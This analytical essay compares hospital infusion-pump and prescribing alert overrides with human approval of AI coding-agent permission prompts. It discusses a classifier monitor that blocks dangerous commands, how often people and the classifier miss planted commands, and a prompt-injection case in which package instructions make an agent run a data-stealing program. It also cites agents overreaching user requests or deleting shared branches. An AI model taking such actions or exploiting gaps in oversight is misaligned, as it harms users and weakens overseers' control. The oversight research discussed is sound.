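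*Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) examined six adult intensive care units at a Boston hospital. Prescribers overrode 93.0% of 1,525 high-dose alerts, almost the same as the soft-limit rate on Baxter's pumps. A pharmacist and a research assistant independently compared the overrides with criteria drawn from guidelines and clinical experience, and judged 88.8% appropriate. For continuous infusions, the category closest to pump dosing, they judged 426 of 429 appropriate, including all 262 for insulin. Many of these orders followed the hospital's own guidelines. The alerts came from a commercial database that was not specific to intensive care and that the hospital had not adapted.

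Reviewers' approval of most overrides doesn't show that Boston resembled Ward A. They would also approve 95% of the overrides on Ward B, because most of its alerts concerned correct doses. To measure vigilance, they would also need to know how many errors the prescribers corrected. In Boston, prescribers made 159 inappropriate overrides and heeded 107 alerts. Even if all 107 concerned real problems, prescribers overrode 60% of the alerts that called for a change.

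Some of the 159 overrides may have been deliberate rather than inattentive. A doctor might have read the alert about an antibiotic and chosen a higher dose than the guidelines allowed. The 15 overrides that let through apparent entry errors, such as an extra zero, are harder to defend.

Wong and colleagues also looked for injuries. Among patients who received the drug, they report 5.0 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides (1 in 20) and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones (10 in 791). They call the difference statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.24, so the difference could easily be chance.

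Reviewers have judged overrides of other alerts appropriate much less often. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) gathered 23 studies of prescribing alerts in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. In another of the intensive care studies, prescribers overrode 96.8% of dose alerts, and reviewers judged only 43.9% of the overrides appropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs and kidney function, and that reviewers approved only 85 of a sample of 289 overrides (29.4%).

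Multiplying the override rate by the share of inappropriate overrides shows how little the override rate reveals:

| Prescribing alerts | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High doses, Boston intensive care | 93.0% | 88.8% | 104 |
| Doses, another intensive care study | 96.8% | 43.9% | 543 |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% | 552 |

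The alerts with the lowest override rate had the most inappropriate overrides. Some of the variation may come from the reviewers, since each study used its own criteria, and a doctor's stated plan to monitor the patient could count as a good reason to override.

The kidney study also shows what looks like alert fatigue. The 40 prescribers who triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest overrode 70% on average. But prescribers with many alerts may have had more patients for whom the alert was wrong. Reviewers found that the most frequent overriders' overrides were appropriate only slightly less often than the others'.

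Reviewers of pump alerts often focus on the errors the pumps stopped. In *Impact of implementing smart infusion pumps in a pediatric intensive care unit* (2013), four pharmacists and four pediatricians in Madrid rated 92 intercepted programming errors and judged 49% to be moderately severe or worse. About 97% of the errors exceeded hard limits. The ratings suggest that the pumps stopped some dangerous entries, but they do not show how many others nurses confirmed after a soft-limit alert.

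Alerts that appear to have been heeded may also need checking. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors who dropped a prescription after an alert later ordered it again. The study counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override, but a log that stops at the first response would record the alert as heeded. Similarly, a nurse can cancel an infusion after a pump alert and restart it in basic mode.

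### Planted errors

Researchers can measure vigilance more directly by planting errors and counting how many of them nurses correct. Because the researchers already know which entries are wrong, they don't have to judge the entries afterward. If each ward had 20 planted errors, nurses on Ward A would correct all 20 and nurses on Ward B about one.

Hospitals cannot safely give real patients dangerous doses to test whether nurses catch them, so researchers use simulated wards. Waterson and colleagues describe a test in which a mannequin's wristband did not match the patient named in the order. Nurses corrected 46% of these errors with a traditional pump, 58% with a smart pump and 88% with a pump that had a barcode reader, which made them check the patient's identity. The test shows how much the equipment can affect whether nurses notice an error, although it did not test soft limits.

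The design of the alert may matter too. In *Smart Pumps*, Pinkney, Fan and colleagues had 24 Toronto nurses run seven infusions on each of three commercial pumps. The nurses' success in responding to soft-limit alerts differed significantly between the pumps. A nurse who needed explicit instructions counted as failing, so some failures may reflect confusion rather than inattention. In a second experiment with 47 nurses, those who took a course based on errors the researchers had observed handled limits no better than those with ordinary training. Pinkney and colleagues recommend alerts that use color and sound sparingly, explain what happened, show the value of the limit and offer clear options.

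Nurses in simulations may take more care than they would on a busy ward because they know researchers are watching. Timing data from real pumps avoid that problem but are harder to interpret. In Riyadh, nurses took an average of 27 seconds to recognize and correct a wrong dose. An override after two seconds might mean the nurse checked nothing, or that they expected the warning and had already checked the dose.

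The approval rate for an AI agent's permission prompts is just as ambiguous. A developer who approves 93% of prompts may be reading all of them or none, and if the agent rarely proposes anything harmful, nearly every approval will look correct afterward. Researchers can test whether the developer is reading by planting a dangerous tool call and making sure it never runs, which is easier than planting errors in patient care.

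## Whether people notice dangerous agent actions when asked to approve them

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

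The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 planted commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's action classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed level regardless of session length.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. Some may have recognized the command as dangerous and approved it anyway. Developers say they are less cautious in similar conditions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 who use agents such as Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in an isolated environment, and 30.8% said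 they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The testers might have refused more often if they had been working on a company's live code.

Other parts of the design should have made the command easier to catch. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command probably had little to do with their task. In the survey, 63.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests they did not expect. An agent's real mistakes tend to arise from the task, as when a developer asks it to clean up old branches and it also deletes the shared copies.

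Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different testers. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked through them quickly from the start.

A refusal rate should also be compared with the rate for harmless commands, because someone who refused every prompt would catch every dangerous one. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. In everyday use, people reject 3% of prompts, so a 5% refusal rate late in a session is barely higher than usual. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the company's own traffic.

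Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier and benefits when agents run longer without interruption, which could bias the result. But the testers would have had to do six and a half times better to match the classifier, and a bias would have to be very large to create a gap that size. The exact figure of 13.6% is less certain.

### Three explanations for alert fatigue

Research on hospital alerts offers three explanations for why people stop responding to them. One is habituation, in which people come to dismiss a repeated alert automatically, without reading it. Another is overload, when people face more alerts than they have time to assess. People may also learn that an alert is usually wrong and start to disregard it. Changing how an alert looks might break the habit, but overload requires showing fewer alerts at once, and an alert people no longer trust has to become more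 accurate.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested whether clinicians ignore alerts because they are overloaded or because they get used to them. It used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, covering 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies and almost 1.3 million care reminders, such as to offer a vaccine. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. But acceptance was 30% lower for each extra reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. If clinicians were getting used to reminders, acceptance of a new one should start high and then fall, but the six new reminders studied showed no such pattern.

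These results favor overload and low credibility as explanations, since a reminder that a clinician has already rejected for the same patient rarely adds useful information. The evidence is weaker for drug alerts because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate could hardly fall further.

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, did find signs of habit. They studied a Singapore hospital that had introduced a reminder about patients with urinary catheters, which none of the 1,152 doctors had seen before. Doctors took an average of 5.90 seconds to deal with it the first time and 2.43 seconds the 60th time. The researchers represented the strength of each doctor's habit as a number, H, which changes after every alert:

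new H = H + α × (a − H)

Here a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 if not, and α sets the speed of learning. With α at 0.05, H rises from 0 to 0.40 after ten alerts and to 0.95 after 60 for a doctor who dismisses every alert. When a doctor's H was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64 to 81% higher, depending on α.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ancker and colleagues tracked acceptance by the month, which could hide a habit that formed within days. The Singapore doctors also had good reason to speed up. The reminder returned each time they opened a patient's record until someone dealt with it, more than 30 times for the average patient, and the doctors didn't need six seconds to reread text they already knew.

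In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers in Seoul examined 382 medication alerts, all of types that emergency doctors often overrode, and judged only 28 relevant to the patient. Doctors overrode 15 of those 28. According to the hospital's log, 7.7% of the alerts that doctors at first obeyed were relevant, compared with 7.0% of those they overrode, so doctors were about as likely to override a relevant alert as an irrelevant one. A clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described the experience this way: "I just know that this is not relevant to me."

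All three explanations fit the fall in Anthropic's experiment. By the 50th prompt, testers had given the same response dozens of times, still had a task to finish and had probably seen only harmless commands. To separate the explanations, Anthropic could have fixed the number of prompts and varied how many were dangerous, or given some testers a break. Habit is a greater risk with permission prompts than with the catheter reminder, whose text never changed, because each permission prompt looks like the last one but contains a new command.

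### Combining a person with the classifier

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. So both stopped the same 137 commands (143 − 6, or 937 − 800), and 110 got past both. If a refusal from either were enough to stop a command, together they would stop 943 (89.6%), only 6 more than the classifier alone.

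Testers were less likely to catch the commands that the classifier missed, which apparently looked harmless to people too. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it allowed (5.2%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (14.6%). At their overall refusal rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

It matters whether the classifier or a person has the final say. Suppose the classifier passed suspicious commands to a person instead of blocking them. That person would never see the 116 commands the classifier allowed. If they treated the other 937 as the testers did, they would approve 800 of them.

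| Who decides | Dangerous commands stopped, of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 143 |
| Classifier alone | 937 |
| Either can refuse | 943 |
| Classifier flags, person has the final say | 137 |

The 13.6% rate in Anthropic's experiment is almost certainly too low an estimate for someone who reviews only a few escalated cases. The testers saw the planted command among routine prompts, with no sign that anything had flagged it. A person who gets three flagged actions a day has time to read them and a reason to be suspicious. The experiment did not test that arrangement, so its result is weak evidence of how such a reviewer would do.

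### Reviewing only escalated actions

With a good filter, very few cases need to reach a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from inside OpenAI. Under manual approval, 720 of them would have interrupted the user. The automatic reviewer denied seven of those 720. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

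*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to testing escalated review. Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. One group had to approve or deny all 18 actions. Another decided on only the 10 that a model had escalated, which included all 7 that went beyond the request. The first group blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and the second blocked 53.9%.

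Problem actions made up 39% of the prompts for the first group and 70% for the second, but the second group was no better at refusing them. It refused a slightly smaller share, though that difference could be chance. This result is discouraging for escalated review. However, Yan's study differs from asking a developer to approve a dangerous command. Eighteen prompts are too few to cause much fatigue, and some users might have welcomed the extra actions, since 88% of the first group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Both groups also read the same neutral description of each action. A prompt that explained why the model had flagged the action might have worked better.

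People can also approve actions they previously said they didn't want. A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance and mostly told the assistant to ask for approval. When it did, they approved 24 of 56 actions that they had earlier said it should never take.

### Prompts and plans

Anthropic reports that in everyday use of Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, which are task outlines that the model presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. In the survey of developers by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, but 20.6% said they approve by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a much smaller study, only 3 of 16 agent users said they read prompts carefully. People probably overstate their own care, so the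 true share who read carefully may be lower in both studies.

Still, approval rates are as ambiguous as pump override rates. Plans may need changing more often than commands, because most commands are routine and a plan is the model's interpretation of a possibly vague request. A user can also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

Users probably see plans less often too, so they have more time for each and are less likely to form a habit of approving them. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes are also the most informative formats, while most approval prompts in commercial products use the least informative, a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. It looks routine, but approving it authorizes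 whatever code the script contains, and even a user who reads the prompt carefully can't tell from it whether the script has a problem.

Anthropic's figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The need for changes, which has nothing to do with danger, could account for most of the gap. A developer might reject a plan because it uses the wrong software library but overlook a line in it about clearing out a database. Researchers could test whether developers notice such a line by planting one in a plan.

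Experiments suggest that people also miss many problems when they review finished work rather than a single command. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers supervise a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect, meaning code that passed the supplied checks but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee of correct code in their own work.

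Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after the agent visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. The numbers are small, but they fit learned credibility, in which people adjust their scrutiny to the agent's recent record. They also suggest that a single success can be enough to relax that scrutiny.

### Whether to keep human approval

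Anthropic argues that a classifier should replace most approval prompts, and cites real sessions as well as the experiment. It used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

But developers choose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who switches out of auto mode when he works on production systems and verifies each tool call by hand. Sessions like his have more opportunities for serious harm, whoever reviews the commands, so the comparison may make manual approval look worse than it is.

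Kunsman's reason is partly accountability. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. A classifier can't answer to a customer for lost data. But developers who are responsible may still approve a deletion without reading the prompt, and holding them accountable afterward doesn't bring the data back. A developer can also be accountable for choosing the classifier and its rules, much as a pharmacy committee is for its dose limits.

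A better argument for asking people is that they have local knowledge. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that human oversight brings in the user's context, preferences and expertise. A developer may know, for instance, that a colleague still needs a branch that looks abandoned. Anthropic says that in most of the classifier's misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. The user could have quickly corrected that mistake. This supports asking people about doubtful cases, provided the classifier can identify them. It does little to support asking about every command, because people who don't read the requests can't apply what they know.

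Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A developer who turns on manual approval for one risky change sees few prompts, knows the system and has something to lose, unlike the people in an experiment who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. No one knows how many dangerous commands such a developer would catch, and this is the most important gap in the evidence. Some users also keep approval for anything that reaches other people. For example, Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages.

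In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts do not produce safe behavior, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. He describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. The instructions for a third-party package tell the agent to fetch files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. A person asked to approve that command would probably approve it too. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that less depends on anyone noticing a bad command.

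## What happens when a dose limit cannot be overridden

A hard limit protects the patient even if the nurse never reads the alert, unless the nurse switches to basic mode. The drawback is that someone who never met the patient set the limit, perhaps months earlier, and the doctor and nurse at the bedside may have a good reason to exceed it.

### Five hospitals that added hard limits

The main before-and-after study concerns vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, such as noradrenaline. *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (Vadiei, Shuman et al., 2017) analyzed pump records from five hospitals in one network between April 2013 and May 2014, a period in which the hospitals added upper hard limits for these drugs. The records contain 19,377 entries from before the change and 46,303 from after it.

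| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that raised an alert | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Alerts that led to a correction | 23.0% | 37.3% |
| Average excess over the soft limit | 188% | 95% |

The correction rate was the study's primary outcome, but hard limits raise it almost by definition, because a nurse who stays in the drug library has to correct the dose after a hard-limit alert. A hospital that made every limit hard would score 100%, even if its nurses were no more attentive than before.

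Suppose nurses went on correcting 23% of soft-limit alerts, exactly as they had before the change. If *s* is the share of alerts that came from hard limits, the overall correction rate would be

s + (1 − s) × 23%

which reaches 37.3% when *s* is about 19%. So if just under a fifth of the later alerts came from hard limits, those alone could account for the whole rise.

The average excess over the soft limit is more informative because it measures the size of the doses. If the soft limit for noradrenaline were 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, a 188% excess would be a dose of 1.44, and a 95% excess would be a dose of about 0.98. Forcing nurses to correct a few doses just above the hard limit would raise the correction rate but barely change this average. To halve it, the hospitals had to get rid of very large doses.

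Before the change, the standard deviation was 380 percentage points, twice the average, which suggests that a few enormous entries pulled the average up. For example, if 95 of every 100 doses over the soft limit exceeded it by 95% and the other five were about 20 times the limit, the average excess would be 188%. Blocking just those five would bring it down to 95%.

Vadiei and colleagues conclude that hard limits reduced the size of the errors that reached patients. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group, and the drop in alerts suggests that something else changed too. Adding a hard limit above a soft one doesn't remove any alerts, because an entry beyond the hard limit would have triggered a soft-limit alert before. Nurses may have entered fewer extreme doses or run more of them in basic mode. The average also combines errors with deliberate high doses, so part of the fall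 could reflect patients who needed a high dose and had trouble getting it.

### Wrong doses on a simulated ward

Trbovich, Pinkney and Cafazzo (2010), in *The impact of traditional and smart pump infusion technology*, used a simulation, where everything but the pump can be kept the same, to compare how nurses handled planted errors with a traditional pump, a smart pump and a smart pump with a barcode reader. This simulation included the wristband test that Waterson and colleagues described, in which the barcode pump helped nurses notice that they had the wrong patient. Dose limits are little use against that error because the dose may be normal for both patients.

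Whether the limit was hard or soft mattered for wrong doses. Trbovich and colleagues found that smart pumps may reduce errors if they have a barcode reader or if the hospital uses only hard limits. This implies that soft limits gave nurses little more help than a traditional pump did, and soft limits may help even less on a busy ward.

### What the Cincinnati pumps refused

In the Cincinnati neonatal unit, the 160 attempts to exceed an upper hard limit averaged about one a week over three years, compared with about 65 a week for upper soft limits. There were also 34 attempts to go below a lower hard limit. Staff programmed several high-risk drugs, including fentanyl, insulin and morphine, at 5 to 24 times the hard maximum. The log records all 160 attempts as cancellations, but only because the pump makes the nurse cancel and start again, so it doesn't show how many nurses had recognized the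 mistake.

Melton and colleagues reviewed 20 of the refusals by hand and found that 15 were true discrepancies. Errors among the hard-limit attempts included misplaced decimal points, mix-ups between two drugs running at the same time, and attempts to give a single large dose through the continuous-infusion setting.

The other five refusals apparently blocked attempts to fill the tubing faster. Filling it took an hour at the ordered rate, so nurses with an urgent case sometimes programmed two to four times the dose to fill it in 15 to 30 minutes. For these patients, the hard limit could have delayed treatment by up to 45 minutes, unless the nurse had another way to fill the line. But a nurse who forgot to lower the rate afterward would overdose the baby, so some of these refusals may also have been useful.

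If the 20 cases were typical, about 120 of the 160 refusals were true discrepancies. The sample is small, so the real number could easily be anywhere from about 80 to 145. Even at the low end, about half the refusals would have been real errors, which seems to be a much higher proportion than for most soft-limit alerts.

### Low concentrations that cause overdoses

Some of the strongest evidence for hard limits concerns drug concentrations that nurses enter by hand. If a bag's concentration isn't in the drug library, the nurse can choose a custom option and type in the amount of drug and the volume. The pump runs a weaker solution faster to deliver the same dose, so if the nurse enters a concentration below the true one, the patient gets too much of the drug.

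ISMP's *Smart Pump Custom Concentrations Without Hard "Low Concentration" Alerts* (2012) describes a hydromorphone overdose. The order was for 2.5 milligrams an hour, and the bag held 20 milligrams in 100 milliliters, so the correct flow was 12.5 milliliters an hour. The nurse entered the concentration as 2.5 milligrams in 100 milliliters, and the pump calculated a flow of 100 milliliters an hour. The patient received the whole bag in one hour, eight times the ordered hourly dose.

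No dose limit, however strict, could have caught this error, because the nurse had entered the correct dose of 2.5 milligrams an hour. Only a concentration check could have helped. The pump did raise a soft alert for low concentration, but the nurse thought it was unimportant and overrode it.

According to ISMP, staff may confuse a "low concentration" alert with a "low dose" alert, which warns that the patient might get too little. Nurses have reason to worry less about low dose alerts. Melton and colleagues say that alerts for doses below a soft minimum have little potential to reduce harm, and Cincinnati's nurses overrode 65% of them. A nurse who has learned that "low" alerts rarely matter will misjudge a low concentration alert, which means a possible overdose. ISMP adds that the pharmacists who build drug libraries may not appreciate the importance of this alert either.

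ISMP lists five more cases. The intended times below come from dividing the amount in the bag by the ordered dose.

| Drug | Ordered per hour | In the bag or syringe | Nurse entered | Intended time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydromorphone | 2.5 mg | 20 mg in 100 mL | 2.5 mg in 100 mL | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| Furosemide | 10 mg | 100 mg in 100 mL | 10 mg in 100 mL | 10 hours | 1 hour |
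| Heparin | 800 units | 25,000 units in 250 mL | 800 units in 250 mL | 31 hours | 1 hour |
| Morphine | 1.5 mg | 55 mg in 55 mL | 1.5 mg in 55 mL | 37 hours | Within an hour |
| Insulin | 12.5 units | 100 units in 100 mL | 5 units in 100 mL | 8 hours | About 20 minutes |
| Milrinone | 2.5 mg | 20 mg in 100 mL | 0.2 mg in 100 mL | 8 hours | Minutes |

In the first four cases, the nurse entered the hourly dose as the amount of drug in the bag. This mistake empties the bag in an hour whatever the drug. If the hourly dose is *D* and the bag's volume is *V*, the entered concentration is D/V, so the pump runs at D ÷ (D/V) = V per hour. The size of the overdose depends on how long the bag should have lasted. The patient on heparin, which prevents clotting, was given 31 times the ordered dose and needed a drug to reverse it, but did not bleed significantly. The morphine patient, who could also request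 extra doses, went to intensive care.

ISMP advises hospitals to set a hard minimum concentration for every drug with a custom option. In the furosemide case, the hospital already had a minimum of 0.2 milligrams per milliliter, but it was soft, so the nurse was able to bypass it after entering 0.1. A hard limit at the same value would have blocked the entry.

A hard minimum on concentration is also unlikely to block correct treatment. Patients differ in how much of a drug they need, so a high dose may be right, but the concentration in the bag doesn't depend on the patient. If a pharmacy never supplies hydromorphone weaker than 0.1 milligrams per milliliter, an entry of 0.025 for one of its bags must be wrong. A minimum of 0.1 would still miss a smaller mistake, such as entering 0.1 for a bag that contains 0.2, which would double the dose. It could also block a correct entry for a bag from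 another hospital, if that bag were weaker than anything the local pharmacy makes.

Hospitals can also remove the need for nurses to type anything. In the heparin, insulin and morphine cases, the correct concentration was already in the library, but the nurses used the custom option anyway. ISMP recommends deleting that option once a drug has a standard concentration. It also suggests checking the final flow rate, since 250 milliliters an hour should look odd for a heparin infusion that normally runs at 8.

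Six years later, NursingCenter's *Programming custom concentrations into smart pumps without hard "low concentration" alerts* (2018) reported an ISMP survey in which almost half of 600 respondents were either unsure whether their pumps had a hard minimum or confused by the question.

### Correct doses that pumps refuse

A hard limit on the dose itself is harder to justify. Two English hospital trusts had far more refusals than Cincinnati, and many of the refused doses seem to have been harmless. *The impact of drug error reduction software*, by Sutherland, Gerrard and colleagues, covers a year of pump records from each trust. The pump's manufacturer, Becton Dickinson, funded the study. Staff ran 338,263 infusions through the drug library, and the pumps refused a dose above a hard limit 6,067 times, or 17.9 per 1,000 infusions.

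Cincinnati's rate was about 0.5 per 1,000 infusion starts. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the English records include drugs that nurses give in separate doses, such as antibiotics, while the Cincinnati study covered only continuous infusions. Still, a gap of more than 30-fold suggests the English limits were much closer to ordinary practice.

Of the 6,067 refused doses, 4,652 (77%) were less than twice the limit. The researchers reviewed a sample of these and attributed them to rounding, small discrepancies and appropriate dose increases, none of which they expected to cause harm. In one example, a nurse programmed a maintenance fluid at 185 milliliters an hour when the limit was 150.

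Twelve pharmacists then rated the potential harm of the other 1,415. They judged that 747 would have done little or no harm and 110 could have caused permanent disability or death. The pharmacists saw only the drug, care area, dose and limit, so they could not tell whether a patient had needed a high dose. By their ratings, about one refusal in 55 prevented a potentially catastrophic dose.

If the trusts had doubled every hard limit, the pumps would have allowed the 4,652 smaller excesses and still refused nearly all of the 110 most dangerous doses. Doubling every limit would be reckless, though, because some drugs have little margin for error, so a hospital would have to decide drug by drug which limits to raise. Potassium chloride, which can stop the heart in overdose, accounted for 28.1% of the refused doses that the pharmacists rated as potentially causing moderate or severe harm.

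A refusal that conflicts with local practice can also be right. In 32 cases, staff tried to give 1,000 milligrams of phenytoin, an antiepileptic drug, over 5 minutes. The limit, which followed international guidelines, required at least 20 minutes. Sutherland and colleagues describe this as a clash between local habits and an attempt to standardize practice. Raising the limit just because staff kept trying to exceed it would be a mistake, particularly as the pharmacists had rated these refusals as preventing severe harm.

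The English findings suggest that hard limits sometimes delay treatment, since some of the refused doses were appropriate increases. But neither the English study nor the Cincinnati one measured how long patients waited or whether the wait harmed them. Hospitals could measure the wait from their own records, because pumps log the time of every action. For each refusal, they could find when the same drug next started for the same patient and check the patient's blood pressure in between. A two-minute wait probably makes no difference for an antibiotic, but it could for noradrenaline when a patient's blood pressure is collapsing.

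### Choosing between a hard and a soft limit

Whether a hard limit is worth having depends largely on how many of the doses above it are errors. In Cincinnati, 15 of the 20 refusals that the researchers reviewed were true discrepancies. If those limits had been soft and nurses had confirmed half of the 15 errors, seven or eight wrong doses would have gone ahead. The hard limits prevented that but slowed down five attempts to fill the tubing, which seems worthwhile. If instead 5 of the 20 had been errors and 15 had been doses that patients needed, the same limits would have prevented two or three wrong doses and delayed treatment 15 times. Developers face much the same choice when they decide whether to make a limit on an AI agent absolute.

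The Cincinnati unit used both soft and hard limits, so nurses could override the limit for most high doses. If it had used only hard limits, set at the same values as its soft ones, the pumps would have blocked all 8,075 high doses that nurses confirmed. There were about 52 of these a week, often for dying patients.

Helsinki's neonatal unit, by contrast, tested only soft limits because some babies need more than the usual maximum. Kuitunen and colleagues acknowledge that an effective system should have hard limits too, but warn that a badly chosen one can prevent legitimate treatment. A hard limit for noradrenaline is difficult to choose because they list usual doses of 0.1 to 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute and rarer doses of "≥ 0.5", with no upper end. A hard limit of 0.8, the figure for adults in Bogotá, would stop a nurse who entered 1.0 instead of 0.1, but it would also block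 a dose of 1.0 for a baby who needed it. With a soft limit of 0.55, the pump would warn the nurse in both cases but let them continue, so the safety of the baby who should get 0.1 would depend on whether the nurse read the warning.

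## How users work outside the limits

When a pump refuses a dose, the nurse can change the dose or switch to basic mode under the Joint Commission's definition of a hard stop. A hard limit is therefore absolute only while the nurse uses the drug library.

Leaving the drug library also removes its other limits. Suppose a doctor wants 0.9 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute for a 70-kilogram patient, just over the hard limit of 0.8. At a concentration of 60 micrograms per milliliter, that is 63 milliliters an hour, so the nurse switches to basic mode and enters 63. If they enter 630 by mistake, the patient gets 9 micrograms per kilogram per minute, a dose the library would have blocked, and the pump gives no warning. The pump also won't check later rate changes until someone programs the infusion through the library again.

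### How many infusions run in basic mode

Melton and colleagues found that 13% of infusion starts in the Cincinnati neonatal unit were in basic mode. In Baxter's data, Souza and colleagues counted 542,051 basic-mode infusions out of 13.7 million (3.9%), but the share ranged from 0.7% to 26.8% across sets of records. The two English trusts that Sutherland and colleagues studied ran only 45% of their 745,170 infusions through the library, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *‘Smart’ IV pumps could save hundreds of lives each year*. A taskforce at the University of California, San Francisco, found 19.5% library compliance on one type of pump. ISMP's target is above 95%. Nurses were already bypassing the library in a controlled trial of smart pumps in 2002.

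These figures depend on what a hospital counts. *Smart pump technology and dose error reduction* (Carrington-Hahn, Gosselin and colleagues, 2025) describes eight pediatric units where earlier figures had put library use and the entry of patients' record numbers at 59% to 73%. When auditors checked pumps on the wards, before any training had begun, they found library compliance of 99.1%. Nurses may have known about the project, and the auditors left out some infusions, such as the flushes that keep lines clear. In a survey of the same units, nurses rated their own library use at about 3 on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (always), which seems lower than the audit result.

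### What nurses do after a refusal

The large studies of pump logs don't report what nurses did right after a hard limit blocked a dose. They might have restarted the infusion in basic mode, lowered the dose, entered the same dose again, or chosen another library entry for the same drug with a different limit.

Hospitals could look for each of these responses in their logs. Switches to basic mode would be the hardest to find because the pump no longer records a drug name. An analyst would have to match infusions by pump and time instead.

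The published counts, such as those of Narváez-Martínez and colleagues for Bogotá, do show how much of the bypass refusals could explain. If every refusal had led to one infusion in basic mode, the shares would be:

| Pump records | Infusions outside the library | Hard-limit refusals | Largest share refusals could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati | About 48,000 | 194 | 0.4% |
| Two English trusts | 406,907 | 6,067 | 1.5% |
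| Bogotá | 12,129 | 5,589 | 46% |
| Baxter | 542,051 | 289,650 | 53% |

In Cincinnati and England, at most 2% of the infusions outside the library came directly from a refusal. The maximum possible share is much higher in the other two datasets, though the true share could still be small. These figures don't measure how many refusals end in basic mode. All 194 refusals in Cincinnati could have ended that way and gone unnoticed among 48,000 other infusions.

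Souza and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.02) between a hospital's rate of hard-limit alerts and its library compliance. If refusals regularly led nurses to bypass the library, hospitals with more of these alerts should have lower compliance. But a nurse who expects a refusal can start in basic mode, which leaves no alert in the log.

### Why staff leave the library

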